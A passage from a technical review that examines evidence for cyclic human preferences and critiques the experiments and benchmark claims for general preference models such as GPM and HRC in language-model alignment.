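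Passing the test doesn't prove consistency either. Suppose that half the time someone has the circular preference A over B, B over C and C over A, and the other half they have the ranking C, B, A. They choose A over B half the time, B over C half the time, and C over A every time. Someone who alternated between the rankings B, C, A and C, A, B would choose at the same rates.

The experiment also showed that the number of cycles is a poor measure of how inconsistent someone is. The two significant violations involved 29 and 46 cyclic triples out of 200, while some people who passed the test had as many as 55. The number of cyclic triples created by reversing a single pair depends on how far apart the two items are in the ranking. In a ranking of 102 items, the reversal creates one cyclic triple if the items are two places apart, and 100 if they are the first and the last.

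### Evidence from response times

People usually choose more slowly, and less consistently, when they like two options almost equally. If random error caused most cycles, a typical cycle should therefore include at least one slow choice. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) looked for cycles of only fast choices in two existing datasets of repeated choices between lotteries. They counted a comparison as fast if a participant's average time on it was below that person's median.

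In the first dataset, the average participant violated weak stochastic transitivity in about 20 of 95 possible cycles, and 54 per cent of these violations involved only fast choices. In the second, the average was 47 of 306, and 90 per cent involved only fast choices. These percentages are hard to interpret without the same figures for sets of choices that did not form a cycle. They also cannot rule out changing preferences, because the supervisor could choose the nearest meeting place instantly every day and still produce a majority cycle over the term.

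The main analysis by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues is stricter. They assume that a person chooses $x$ over $y$ when

$$v(x, y) + \varepsilon_{xy} > 0,$$

where $v$ is the strength of the person's preference and $\varepsilon_{xy}$ is noise, which may differ from pair to pair. The values of $v$ can form a cycle. Choice frequencies and response times together can sometimes reveal whether $v$ is positive or negative, without any assumption about how the noise is distributed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that a substantial share of violations remain under this method, and claim that no combination of noise and changing but consistent preferences could explain them. Their conclusion depends on faster choices indicating stronger preferences, which might not hold for someone who answers quickly out of habit.

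The cycles they describe as typical do not support Tversky's explanation. In their example, a person repeatedly accepts a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepts a much worse chance for a much larger prize. Tversky's participants did the reverse, choosing the larger prize between neighbouring gambles and the better chance between a and e. A rule of ignoring small differences in probability can explain only Tversky's pattern. Birnbaum (2010) also tested lexicographic semiorders on individual choices and found that few people's choices fitted any version of the rule.

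Researchers still disagree about whether human preferences contain cycles. Butler and Pogrebna reported evidence of circular preferences among their lotteries, using both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality as tests. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Birnbaum later argued that people with changing preferences could have made the same choices if they also made occasional errors. Some people probably have circular preferences among gambles chosen to produce them, but these experiments cannot show how often that happens with ordinary options.

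### How often majorities form cycles

Most developers train on pooled judgements, so majority cycles may matter to them even if cycles within one person's preferences are rare. The usual way to estimate how often majority cycles occur is to assume that each rater independently has an equal chance of holding any of the six possible rankings of three answers. Three raters can then have $6^3 = 216$ combinations of rankings. A majority cycle requires the three raters to hold ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, or the reverse rankings CBA, BAC and ACB, one each. There are six ways to assign each set to the raters, so the probability is 12 in 216, or 5.6 per cent.

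With five raters the probability is 6.9 per cent. As the number of raters grows, it approaches

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3} \approx 8.8\%.$$

These cycles arise by chance, because every pair is tied in the population when all rankings are equally likely. If the population has a clear majority on every pair, a large enough panel will almost always reproduce those majorities and therefore show a cycle only if the population has one.

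The simulation by Liu and colleagues described earlier gave about 6 per cent, which approximates the exact probability of 1 in 16. Neither figure is an estimate for real raters. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that majority cycles occur in practice, but a single example does not show how common they are in elections or surveys.

### Why more answers make a cycle more likely

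Even if any three answers rarely form a cycle, a large set contains many groups of three. The theorem of Liu and colleagues introduced earlier also shows how fast the probability of a cycle rises. For $n$ answers and a panel of at least three raters,

$$P(\text{at least one majority cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. Besides independent rankings from a single Luce model, the theorem assumes that the weights of all the answers stay between two fixed positive limits. The limits prevent some answers from becoming overwhelmingly better than others as the set grows. When all rankings are equally likely, the same constants work for panels of any size. Otherwise, they depend on the limits and the number of raters.

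The probability of a cycle rises quickly with the number of answers because each separate group of three answers is another chance for a cycle to form. Under the Luce model, how raters rank one group is independent of how they rank another. With three raters and equally likely rankings, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, so if $n$ answers are divided into separate groups of three, the chance that no group forms one is $(17/18)^{n/3}$. The probability of at least one cycle is therefore at least 43 per cent with 30 answers and more than 99 per cent with 300. With six answers, this lower bound is only about 11 per cent.

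A cycle somewhere in a large set may not affect which answer is best. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle, but a majority prefers a fourth to each of them. A developer could train a model to give the fourth answer and ignore the cycle. They also prove, however, that such a winner becomes less likely as the set grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its probability shrinks in proportion to

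$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil},$$

where $m$ is the number of raters and $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ is half that number, rounded up. With three raters this is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many answers makes a winner about ten times less likely. The probability still falls to zero if a minority of the raters have arbitrary rankings.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will usually fail to represent human preferences accurately. But the population's preferences in their model contain no cycle, so their theorem supports this conclusion only when a developer tries to reproduce the majority votes of a limited panel.

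### What comparisons of model answers can show

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause write in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that real preference data often contains cycles. They base this partly on work by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, whose participants chose between lotteries. None of the experiments on people described above measured cycles in preferences among model answers.

The closest figure comes from the human comparisons of summaries in *Aligning with Logic*, where 1.6 per cent of sets contained a cycle before the researchers added noise. That is surprisingly low, given how easily random errors create cycles in sets of five. The raters may have been unusually consistent, but missing comparisons could also have hidden many cycles.

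A dataset with one pair of answers per prompt cannot reveal a cycle, however many prompts it contains. Raters must compare every pair among at least three answers to the same prompt. Pásztor and colleagues show how a missing pair can mislead a reward model. If nobody compares A with C in the 40/35/25 population, the data look transitive, because the remaining majorities prefer A to B and B to C, and a Bradley-Terry model ranks A first. The data also look transitive if a different pair is missing, but the model ranks B first when A against B is missing and C first when B against C is missing.

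In some datasets, raters rank several answers or score each one. An individual rater's responses then cannot form a cycle, because scores and rankings always put answers in order. The absence of individual cycles in such data therefore doesn't show whether direct comparisons would have produced them. Majority cycles can still appear if several people judge the same answers.

The number of raters also matters. Suppose 55 per cent of the population prefers one answer to another, and five randomly chosen raters vote. The minority's answer wins if at most two of them vote with the true majority:

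$$0.45^5 + 5(0.55)(0.45)^4 + 10(0.55)^2(0.45)^3 \approx 0.41.$$

Suppose that a population ranks three responses A, B, C, with a 55 per cent majority on every pair, and that five new raters judge each pair. The majority of the five raters will be wrong about a given pair 41 per cent of the time. Their votes across the three pairs will form a false cycle 24 per cent of the time, nearly as often as coin flips would. Reducing the chance of a wrong majority on a pair to 5 per cent would take about 270 raters per pair.

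Small panels can also miss a real cycle. In the 40/35/25 population, five new raters per pair would reproduce all three majorities only 47 per cent of the time.

Having the same people judge all three pairs reduces false cycles. If all rankings are equally likely, five consistent raters produce a false cycle 6.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if different raters judge each pair. Using the same raters also lets researchers check whether individuals are consistent, which is impossible if nobody sees more than one pair.

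To separate a rater's stable cycles from random errors, researchers need repeated judgements. Four answers make six pairs, so judging each pair 20 times would take 120 comparisons per prompt. The students in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment made 818 choices each, enough for fewer than seven prompts. Regenwetter and colleagues also recommend letting people say they have no preference.

Memory is a greater problem with written answers than with gambles. Tversky's participants could not say for certain whether they had seen any pair before, but a rater may easily recognise a distinctive poem and repeat an earlier judgement. Twenty identical judgements could then reflect one remembered decision. Leaving several days between repetitions or paraphrasing the answers would help, although a paraphrase might change which answer the rater prefers.

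## What tests of preference models show

Few datasets contain human judgements on every pair among several model answers, so researchers have tested general preference models in other ways. Some build artificial cycles and check whether a model can reproduce them. Others use ordinary benchmarks to check whether a model prefers the answer already marked as better. GPM beat scalar reward models on both tests, but neither result shows that it learned cycles in real people's preferences.

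### Cycles built from AI ratings

Zhang and colleagues built their cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which the language model GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They at first described the resulting labels as "human-provided preferences", but no person made these comparisons.

The criterion changes from one comparison to the next, as in the constructed cycles described earlier. Each label records which answer won but not on which criterion. Leaving out one criterion at a time produced four datasets of between 216 and 363 instances. If an instance is one pair, the smallest dataset contains 72 triples and the largest 121.

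The ratings below come from an example in the paper's appendix. The prompt asks for a history of the Mississippi Arts Center in Jackson.

| Answer | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Answer A beats answer B on honesty, B beats answer C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness, which makes a cycle. The cycle disappears when all three answers are compared on the same criterion. The ranking from best to worst is A, C, B on honesty; C, A, B on helpfulness; and C, B, A on instruction following. On truthfulness, B comes first and the other two tie. The four ratings add up to 17 for C, 14 for A and 13 for B.

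The same ratings also support the opposite cycle, in which A beats C on honesty, C beats B on helpfulness, and B beats A on truthfulness. Both cycles are possible whenever each answer is the best of the three on a different criterion, because each can then beat either of the others. The ratings don't favor either direction, so the labels for such a triple depend on a choice by the dataset's builders.

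That choice may have followed a rule. Zhang and colleagues describe one cycle as instruction following over honesty, honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over instruction following. If they always used this order, an answer that stands out for honesty would always beat one that stands out for truthfulness. A model could learn that pattern from the text and apply it to new prompts, but it would be learning their rule rather than a human preference.

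### The appendix examples

Zhang and colleagues use the arts centre example and one other to show that cycles can occur "even without changing the criteria". They suggest that A beats B because it is more accurate, that some evaluators would prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, and that others would prefer C to A because C is thorough. Each preference has a different reason, and different people may hold them. Majority preferences in such a group could still form a cycle, but only if more than half of its members held each preference, and Zhang and colleagues report no votes.

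Their explanation also conflicts with the ratings. They call A more accurate than B, yet A scores 3 for truthfulness and B scores 5. B's top score is accompanied by a comment that the answer contains factual errors.

The prompt in the second example is a request for more details about a school cooking competition. Answer A is rated highest for instruction following, B for honesty and C for truthfulness, so these ratings also support a cycle in either direction. As printed, answer A opens with a paragraph about the Mississippi Arts Center that was apparently pasted in from the first example by mistake.

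Someone who preferred whichever answer was better on more criteria could have circular preferences, as with the lotteries described earlier. But this rule does not produce a cycle in either example. In the first, C beats B on three criteria to one and beats A on two to one. In the second, B and C both beat A and tie with each other. The examples show how someone's preferences might become circular, but they are not evidence that anyone's are.

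### What a single score can achieve

Zhang and colleagues trained GPM and a Bradley-Terry model on each of the four sets, starting from Gemma-2B, a small open language model. The table shows how often each model predicted the recorded winner.

| Criterion left out | Bradley-Terry model | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 62.4% | 100% |
| Honesty | 61.6% | 100% |
| Truthfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
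| Helpfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

A scalar model puts the three answers in some order, and any order agrees with either one or two of the three links in a cycle. Three of the six possible orders agree with two links, and the other three agree with one. The model's accuracy on such a set must therefore lie between one third and two thirds, and a random order gives 50 per cent on average. (If a set also contained longer cycles, its ceiling would be higher. In a cycle of four answers, for example, a ranking can agree with three of the four links.)

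Zhang and colleagues write that any Bradley-Terry model "behaves like a random guess" on cyclic preferences, but that describes only one of their four results. On another set, the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy was 62.9 per cent, which means that it got two of the three links right in about 89 per cent of triples. This is close to the best possible, because no Bradley-Terry model can get all three links of a cycle right. GPM scored 37 points higher on that set, but 33 of those points were guaranteed because the set was built from cycles.

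The Bradley-Terry model's training does not push it towards this ceiling. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the differences in score between the winner and loser of each link. They add up to zero, because each answer wins once and loses once. The training loss for the triple is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \log\left(1 + e^{-d_i}\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \log\left(2\cosh\frac{d_i}{2}\right), \qquad d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0.$$

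The loss is smallest, about 2.08, when all three answers have the same score and the model predicts 50 per cent for every pair. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model would get two pairs right, but its confident mistake on the third would raise the loss to 2.75.

Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, however small the difference. Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 raise the loss by less than half a per cent above its minimum and get two of the three links right. Reversing the scores gets only one link right but leaves the loss the same, because the hyperbolic cosine has the same value for $d$ and $-d$. Training a scalar model equally on all three links therefore does not favour the more accurate order. Over many triples, we would expect an accuracy of about 50 per cent.

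The three results above 60 per cent therefore need another explanation. Perhaps training did not include every link equally often. The order of the examples may also have mattered, since the models learned from one example at a time.

### Memorising the labels

Zhang and colleagues trained on these sets for 50 epochs, or complete passes through the data. With one example per update, that is 10,800 to 18,150 updates for a few hundred labels. For their main benchmark, they trained for only two epochs on 80,000 comparisons, or about 5,000 updates of 32 comparisons each. A model with two billion parameters could easily memorise so few labels after seeing each one 50 times.

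Whether memorization explains the perfect scores depends on how the training and test data were separated. The paper says the models were tested on the training dataset with different pairs, which could mean several things. For example, the models may have trained on two links of each triple and been tested on the third.

A scalar model's accuracy on that test should be close to zero, not 50 to 63 per cent. Having learned that A beats B and B beats C, it would predict that A beats C, but in these datasets C always beats A. If the test included all three links, the model would get the two it had trained on right and the third wrong, for an accuracy of 67 per cent. This is closer to three of the four results, but two thirds of the test pairs would also have appeared in training.

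GPM would not automatically get the third link right either. With vectors of length 1 in a single plane, A's score against B is highest when B is a quarter turn anticlockwise from A. Training on A over B and B over C therefore pushes B towards a quarter turn from A, and C towards a further quarter turn from B. A and C end up on opposite sides of the circle, where GPM gives each a 50 per cent chance of beating the other, so the model would need other information to predict the third link reliably.

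The way the data was selected gives the model a clue. Every triple is a cycle, so the first two preferences determine the third. A model could exploit this by learning to place successive answers slightly more than a quarter turn apart. That would make it less accurate on ordinary data, where A usually beats C if A beats B and B beats C. Adding an equal number of triples without cycles would remove the clue.

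The README for the released code, reproduced on the Ecosyste.ms page *General Preference Model (GPM)* (2024), lists scripts for training, running the RewardBench benchmark and testing on a custom dataset. It does not mention the cyclic sets, so it leaves unclear how Zhang and colleagues divided the pairs.

### A cycle with a dominant answer

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* adds a fourth, dominant answer to each constructed cycle. This answer has higher ratings than the other three on all the selected criteria, so it beats them whichever criterion is used. Of the six pairs in each set of four, three include the dominant answer and three form the cycle.

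GPM and HRC learned these pairs in two stages. Accuracy rose from about 50 to 75 per cent as the models identified the dominant answer, and then to 100 per cent as they learned the cycle. A model that gets the three dominant pairs right and guesses on the other three would average 4.5 correct out of six, which matches the 75 per cent.

A scalar model can score the dominant answer above the others and get two of the three cyclic links right, so its accuracy can be at most five sixths, or 83.3 per cent. Its training loss favours a tie among the three answers in the cycle, so we expect accuracy nearer 75 per cent. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports no result for a scalar model on this set.

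A GPM with only one plane also gets at most five of the six pairs right because, as explained earlier, it cannot represent a cycle together with an answer that beats every member. Consistent with this limit, it failed to learn the cycle in the experiment.

HRC identified the dominant answer faster than a GPM with two planes and reached a higher final accuracy. Since two planes are enough to represent this pattern, the advantage must come from how easily each model learns it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* does not give the size of the dataset or say whether the test pairs were separate from the training pairs. The result shows that HRC can fit the pattern, but not that it would detect a cycle among new answers.

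### Results on RewardBench

RewardBench tests whether a preference model picks the better of two answers. Its four sections cover open conversation; trick questions and subtle differences in instructions; refusal of harmful requests; and reasoning and code. The final score is the average accuracy across the sections.

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models and GPMs on 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection. With Gemma-2B, the best GPM averaged 82.29 per cent, compared with 74.85 per cent for the Bradley-Terry model. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was smaller, at 91.90 per cent compared with 90.56 per cent.

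A scalar model could get a perfect score on RewardBench by giving every preferred answer a 1 and every rejected answer a 0. Two answers cannot form a cycle, so GPM's ability to represent cycles could not have directly raised its score. Its extra flexibility might have helped indirectly if the training data contained conflicting comparisons that a single score could not fit, but a gain on RewardBench could also have many other explanations.

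The size of the gain also depends heavily on how the models were trained. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* retrained both models from scratch and found a much smaller difference.

| Experiment | Base model | Bradley-Terry | Best GPM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, first version | Gemma-2B | 68.9 | 74.5 | 5.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, final version | Gemma-2B | 74.85 | 82.29 | 7.44 |
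| *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | Gemma-2B | 79.76 | 80.99 | 1.23 |
| Zhang and colleagues, first version | Llama-3.1-8B | 91.1 | 92.1 | 1.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, final version | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.56 | 91.90 | 1.34 |
| *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.46 | 91.14 | 0.68 |

Zhang and colleagues claimed a margin of up to 9.1 per cent in a workshop version of their paper. Between the first and final versions, the score of a Gemma-2B GPM with two numbers per answer rose from 71.5 to 80.33. This rise is larger than any difference in the table between GPM and the Bradley-Terry model, even though the type of preference model stayed the same.

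The gap is smaller in the repeat experiment mostly because the Bradley-Terry model scored 4.9 points higher than in the final version of the original paper. The scale of the training loss may explain this improvement. GPM's loss multiplies each score by ten before converting it to a probability, while the Bradley-Terry loss that Zhang and colleagues give does not. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* used the same factor for every model. Without this factor, a scalar score can still grow as large as necessary, but it may grow too slowly in two epochs. The two experiments may also have used different versions of the Skywork data, so the factor may not be the cause.

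Comparing the best of several GPMs with a single Bradley-Terry model adds to the apparent gain. In the final version, the Gemma-2B GPMs with two, four, six and eight numbers per answer scored 80.33, 80.43, 82.29 and 81.00. Their average, 81.01, is still 6.2 points above the Bradley-Terry model but 1.3 points below the headline result.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 versions of GPM with Llama-3.1-8B, varying the vector size, whether the vectors had unit length, and whether they were scaled by prompt. Three of the 16 scored below the Bradley-Terry model, so these details can decide whether GPM improves on it.

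### Results on RewardBench 2

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also tested its models on RewardBench 2, in which a model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The table shows the average accuracy across six subject areas.

| Model | Numbers per answer | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| GPM | 2 | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| GPM | 4 | 56.40 | 69.69 |
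| HRC | 2 + 1 | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| HRC | 4 + 1 | 57.12 | 70.67 |

Preferences among four answers can form a cycle, but representing one does not improve a model's score on this test. A scalar model can get every question right by giving the correct answer the highest score, even if preferences among the three wrong answers form a cycle.

With Llama-3.1-8B, neither GPM did better than the Bradley-Terry model. The best HRC scored 0.85 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model overall. Among the six areas, it scored 3.8 points higher on both factual accuracy and Focus, but 4.4 points lower on mathematics.

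The reported percentages imply that each area has between about 100 and 500 questions. With sets of this size, the average across the six areas has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The uncertainty in the difference between two models may be smaller, because they answer the same questions and often make the same mistakes. Even so, a single training run cannot establish a lead of 0.85 points.

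*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* emphasizes the Ties area, where several answers are correct and a model should rank all of them above the wrong ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, HRC scored 74.51 per cent and the Bradley-Terry model scored 73.53. The reported scores fit a set of 102 questions, so HRC's lead amounts to one question. Ties also has little to do with cycles, since a scalar model can give all the correct answers the same high score.

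The paper's ablations, which remove one feature of a model at a time, suggest how much these results can vary. Removing HRC's scaling by prompt, its limit on the scalar score or the fixed length of its vectors had effects on the average ranging from a loss of 1.14 points to a gain of 0.58. These changes are about as large as HRC's lead over the other models. The simpler model did better in three of the 12 experiments.

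### Ranking information in the cyclic part

As noted earlier, HRC's vectors can pick up some of the ranking that its scalar score is meant to hold. The average vector in the trained Gemma-2B model, about $(0.13, -0.51)$, makes it possible to calculate how much. In a single plane, the average score of an answer with vector $(a_i, b_i)$ against all the others is

$$a_i(-0.51) - b_i(0.13) = -0.51a_i - 0.13b_i.$$

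For vectors of length 1, this average can range from −0.53 to 0.53 before the prompt scales it. The largest possible score for a single comparison is 1, so the supposedly cyclic part can rank some answers well above others. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* acknowledges that this part may contain ranking information, but still presents HRC's benchmark results as evidence that HRC captures complex preferences better than GPM.

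An average vector of zero would not prove that the two parts were separate, because the average covers answers to many prompts, while a cycle involves answers to the same prompt. Vectors for one prompt could point mostly one way and those for another prompt the opposite way, making the overall average zero even though both sets contained a ranking.

GPM has no separate scalar score, so its vectors must represent the ranking as well as any cycles. RewardBench would not reveal whether a GPM keeps its vectors within half a circle for every prompt, in which case it would never predict a cycle. The vectors might still help such a model, for example because their limited length prevents extremely confident predictions, but that benefit would be unrelated to cycles.

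### Controls that would help

A fairer comparison would give the scalar model as many parameters as GPM, use the same scaling in the loss, and try equally many settings for each model. The scalar model could produce eight numbers for each answer, weight them according to the prompt, and add them up to get one score. It could not represent a cycle, but would share most of GPM's other features. If it matched GPM on RewardBench, GPM's gain would have come from those features.

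Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much the scores vary by chance. As a rough guide, the scores of the 16 Gemma-2B versions of GPM have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, although some of that comes from real differences in design. If repeated runs varied by the same amount, the difference between two models' averages over five runs each would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 1.23 points but not to measure it precisely.

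A simple way to check for memorisation on the constructed cycles is to choose the winner of each pair with a coin toss. A model that still reached 100 per cent on its training pairs would be memorising them, since the labels would have no pattern to learn. The scalar model's maximum accuracy would rise to 91.7 per cent, because only two of the eight possible outcomes for a triple are cycles. Most of its disadvantage on the original sets therefore arises because those sets were selected to contain only triples it cannot fit.

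The more important test would use prompts that were not in the training data. If GPM scored well above two thirds on new cycles, it would have learned a pattern that no scalar model could express. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. Because the smallest set has only 72 triples, researchers would need to rotate the held-out prompts so that every triple could be tested. They should also include triples without cycles, so that a model could not succeed by predicting a cycle every time.

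Researchers could also test HRC by switching off its vectors after training and measuring accuracy with the scalar score alone. A large drop would show that the vectors mattered, but they might be helping to rank the answers rather than capturing cycles. To isolate the cyclic part, researchers could subtract each answer's average vector score against a large set of answers to the same prompt.

None of these controls would show whether the cycles a model predicts exist among people. Researchers could test this by having a model trained on ordinary data compare several answers to each of many new prompts. They could then select the triples it most confidently predicts to be cycles, along with triples it clearly ranks, and ask a large group of raters to judge every pair. If the model had learned something about human cycles, majority cycles should be more common in the triples it predicted to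 be cycles than in those it ranked.

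## What win rates show about trained policies

Most studies of preference models end by training a policy and testing it. The usual experiment has four steps.

1. Start from a language model that already follows instructions, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt, compare them with the preference model, and update the policy with an algorithm such as SPPO.
3. Repeat, normally for three rounds.
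4. Give the trained policy new prompts, and have an LLM judge compare its answers with those of a fixed opponent.

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the policy's answer. The most common test, AlpacaEval 2.0, compares the policy's answers to 805 prompts with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. With that many prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, and differences between training runs add uncertainty.

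Munos and colleagues made a more direct comparison when testing Nash learning on summarisation. Their Nash-trained policy beat one trained with a scalar reward model 59.8 per cent of the time. PaLM 2, a large Google language model, judged the summaries, so the figure does not measure how often people would prefer the Nash policy's summaries.

### GPM's longer answers

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO, using either a GPM or a Bradley-Terry model to compare its answers. The results below are for preference models with two billion parameters. GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge.

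| Round | Bradley-Terry: raw win rate | Length-controlled | Tokens per answer | GPM: raw win rate | Length-controlled | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.34 | 23.07 | 1,959 | 23.34 | 23.07 | 1,959 |
| 1 | 31.59 | 31.95 | 1,939 | 32.48 | 30.87 | 2,066 |
| 2 | 36.77 | 36.00 | 2,032 | 40.76 | 34.54 | 2,301 |
| 3 | 42.12 | 40.01 | 2,136 | 45.61 | 36.06 | 2,498 |

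After three rounds, the GPM policy is 3.5 points ahead on the raw win rate and 4 points behind on the length-controlled one. LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, and the length-controlled rate is meant to remove this effect. It is an estimate of what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long, based on a statistical model in which the judge's verdict depends on the two policies, the prompt and the difference in length.

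The same pattern appears in the rest of the experiment. Zhang and colleagues also used preference models with eight billion parameters and their own training method, GPO, bringing the total to twelve matched comparisons over three rounds. GPM has the higher raw win rate in all twelve, but the higher length-controlled rate in only two, both from the first round. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, GPM has the higher raw rate in all twelve and the higher length-controlled rate in four. In the third round, its length-controlled rate is lower in every comparison under both judges.

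Only the raw win rates support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that GPM improves alignment. They suggest that GPM may more accurately score comprehensive answers, meaning those that are helpful, detailed and well written. If so, training would produce longer answers because they are better, and adjusting for length would hide a real improvement.

This is possible, since the adjustment does not distinguish padding from useful detail. But one of the paper's results suggests that answers can become too long. After three rounds of GPO with the larger GPM, answers averaged 3,249 tokens, and the policy's score on the conversation test MT-Bench was 7.54, down from 8.03 before training. The matching Bradley-Terry policy averaged 1,969 tokens and scored 8.26. Yet the GPM policy had the higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval, 41.54 per cent against 38.56 per cent.

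They also tried a length-normalised version of GPO. Ordinary GPO adjusts the policy so that the change in an answer's log-probability matches its average score $\hat s$ divided by a constant $\beta$. The new version first divides that change by the answer's length $|y|$:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} \approx \frac{\hat s(y \succ \pi_t)}{\beta}.$$

The table compares the one reported round of training with the smaller preference models to the first round of ordinary GPO. GPT-4o-mini judged both.

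| Training | Preference model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPO | Bradley-Terry | 49.94 | 53.15 | 1,929 |
| Ordinary GPO | GPM | 57.12 | 55.66 | 2,102 |
| Length-normalised | Bradley-Terry | 43.38 | 45.51 | 1,951 |
| Length-normalised | GPM | 48.31 | 45.55 | 2,112 |

Normalisation did not shorten the answers, and both policies did worse with it than with ordinary GPO. Zhang and colleagues take the 0.04-point lead in the last column of win rates as a sign that normalisation can help, but GPM's length-controlled lead was 2.5 points without it.

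The formula helps explain why the answers stayed long. Multiplying both sides by $|y|$ shows that an answer of 400 tokens should gain twice as much log-probability as an answer of 200 tokens with the same positive score. Normalisation therefore does not discourage long answers to which the preference model gives positive scores. A more direct remedy would be to remove the effect of length from the preference model's scores, or to train on pairs of similar length.

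### HRC and a second test of GPM

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* repeated the comparison with newly trained preference models and added HRC, which combines a scalar score with GPM vectors. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4o-mini judged the AlpacaEval responses. DSPPO is a version of SPPO that changes the weights of HRC's scalar and vector parts between rounds. The table gives third-round results with preference models built on Gemma-2B and on Llama-3.1-8B.

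| Training signal and method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (2B / 8B) | Arena-Hard (2B / 8B) | MT-Bench (2B / 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.08 / 40.56 | 40.9 / 43.7 | 8.08 / 7.99 |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.25 / 41.14 | 42.1 / 41.2 | 7.70 / 7.55 |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.00 / 40.62 | 43.6 / 44.6 | 8.11 / 8.21 |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.75 / 41.90 | 46.8 / 44.7 | 8.24 / 7.86 |

GPM's large length-controlled deficit did not recur with the smaller preference models, where the length-controlled win rates were almost equal. GPM's policy averaged 2,168 tokens and the Bradley-Terry policy 2,049, a much smaller gap than in the first experiment. The choice of judge does not explain the change, because GPM's deficit in the first experiment was also large under GPT-4o-mini, at 60.77 against 66.81 per cent after three rounds. The experiments also differ in the starting policy and in how the preference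 models were trained, and it is hard to say which of these mattered. GPM has no clear advantage in either experiment once length is taken into account.

With the smaller preference model, the HRC policy trained with SPPO scored 2.9 points higher on AlpacaEval than the Bradley-Terry policy, and using DSPPO added another 1.75 points. With the larger model, these gains shrank to 0.06 and 1.28 points. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

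*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* attributes HRC's lead partly to concise answers and says GPM inflates length. But HRC trained with SPPO produced longer answers than GPM, at 2,191 tokens, and only the DSPPO policy's answers were shorter, at 2,111. The paper also compares HRC's MT-Bench score of 8.29 from the second round with GPM's 7.70 from the third. GPM scored 7.98 in the second round.

A DSPPO experiment gives more evidence about the role of cycles. It varied $\lambda$, which controls how far the weights of HRC's ranking and cyclic parts start from 1. The policies below were all trained for three rounds with the larger HRC.

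| $\lambda$ | Weights in round 1 (ranking, cyclic) | Weights in round 3 | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1, 3 | −0.15, 2.15 | 37.27 |
| −1 | 0, 2 | 0.42, 1.58 | 38.66 |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 40.62 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 1.58, 0.42 | 41.90 |
| 2 | 3, −1 | 2.15, −0.15 | 40.15 |

At $\lambda = 2$ the cyclic part has a negative weight in every round, so training pushes against any cycles HRC has learned. The policy still scores within half a point of the one trained on the unmodified signal. If learned cycles were an important source of improvement, reversing them should have lowered the score more.

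At $\lambda = -2$ the ranking part is reversed, yet the win rate still rises from 33.13 per cent before training to 37.27 per cent. The supposedly cyclic part must therefore contain much of the information about which answers are better, as the average vector described earlier also suggests. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* presents these results as support for learning the ranking first and cycles later, but a simpler reading is that the ranking accounts for most of the improvement.

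A human annotator compared 500 pairs of AlpacaEval answers, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with this person on 442 (88.4 per cent). This is useful evidence that the judge's choices are sensible, but one annotator cannot represent a population whose members disagree. Two other judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, ranked the Bradley-Terry, GPM and HRC policies in the same order as GPT-4o-mini. All three judged the same trained models, so their agreement does not show how much the order would vary if the training were repeated.

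A stronger policy, a compressed version of Gemma-2-9B-it, also did better with HRC and DSPPO. After three rounds, its length-controlled win rate was 52.20 per cent, against 48.79 per cent with the Bradley-Terry model and SPPO. The two setups used different preference models and training methods, so the 3.4-point difference cannot be credited to either change alone.

### Multiplayer and Stackelberg training

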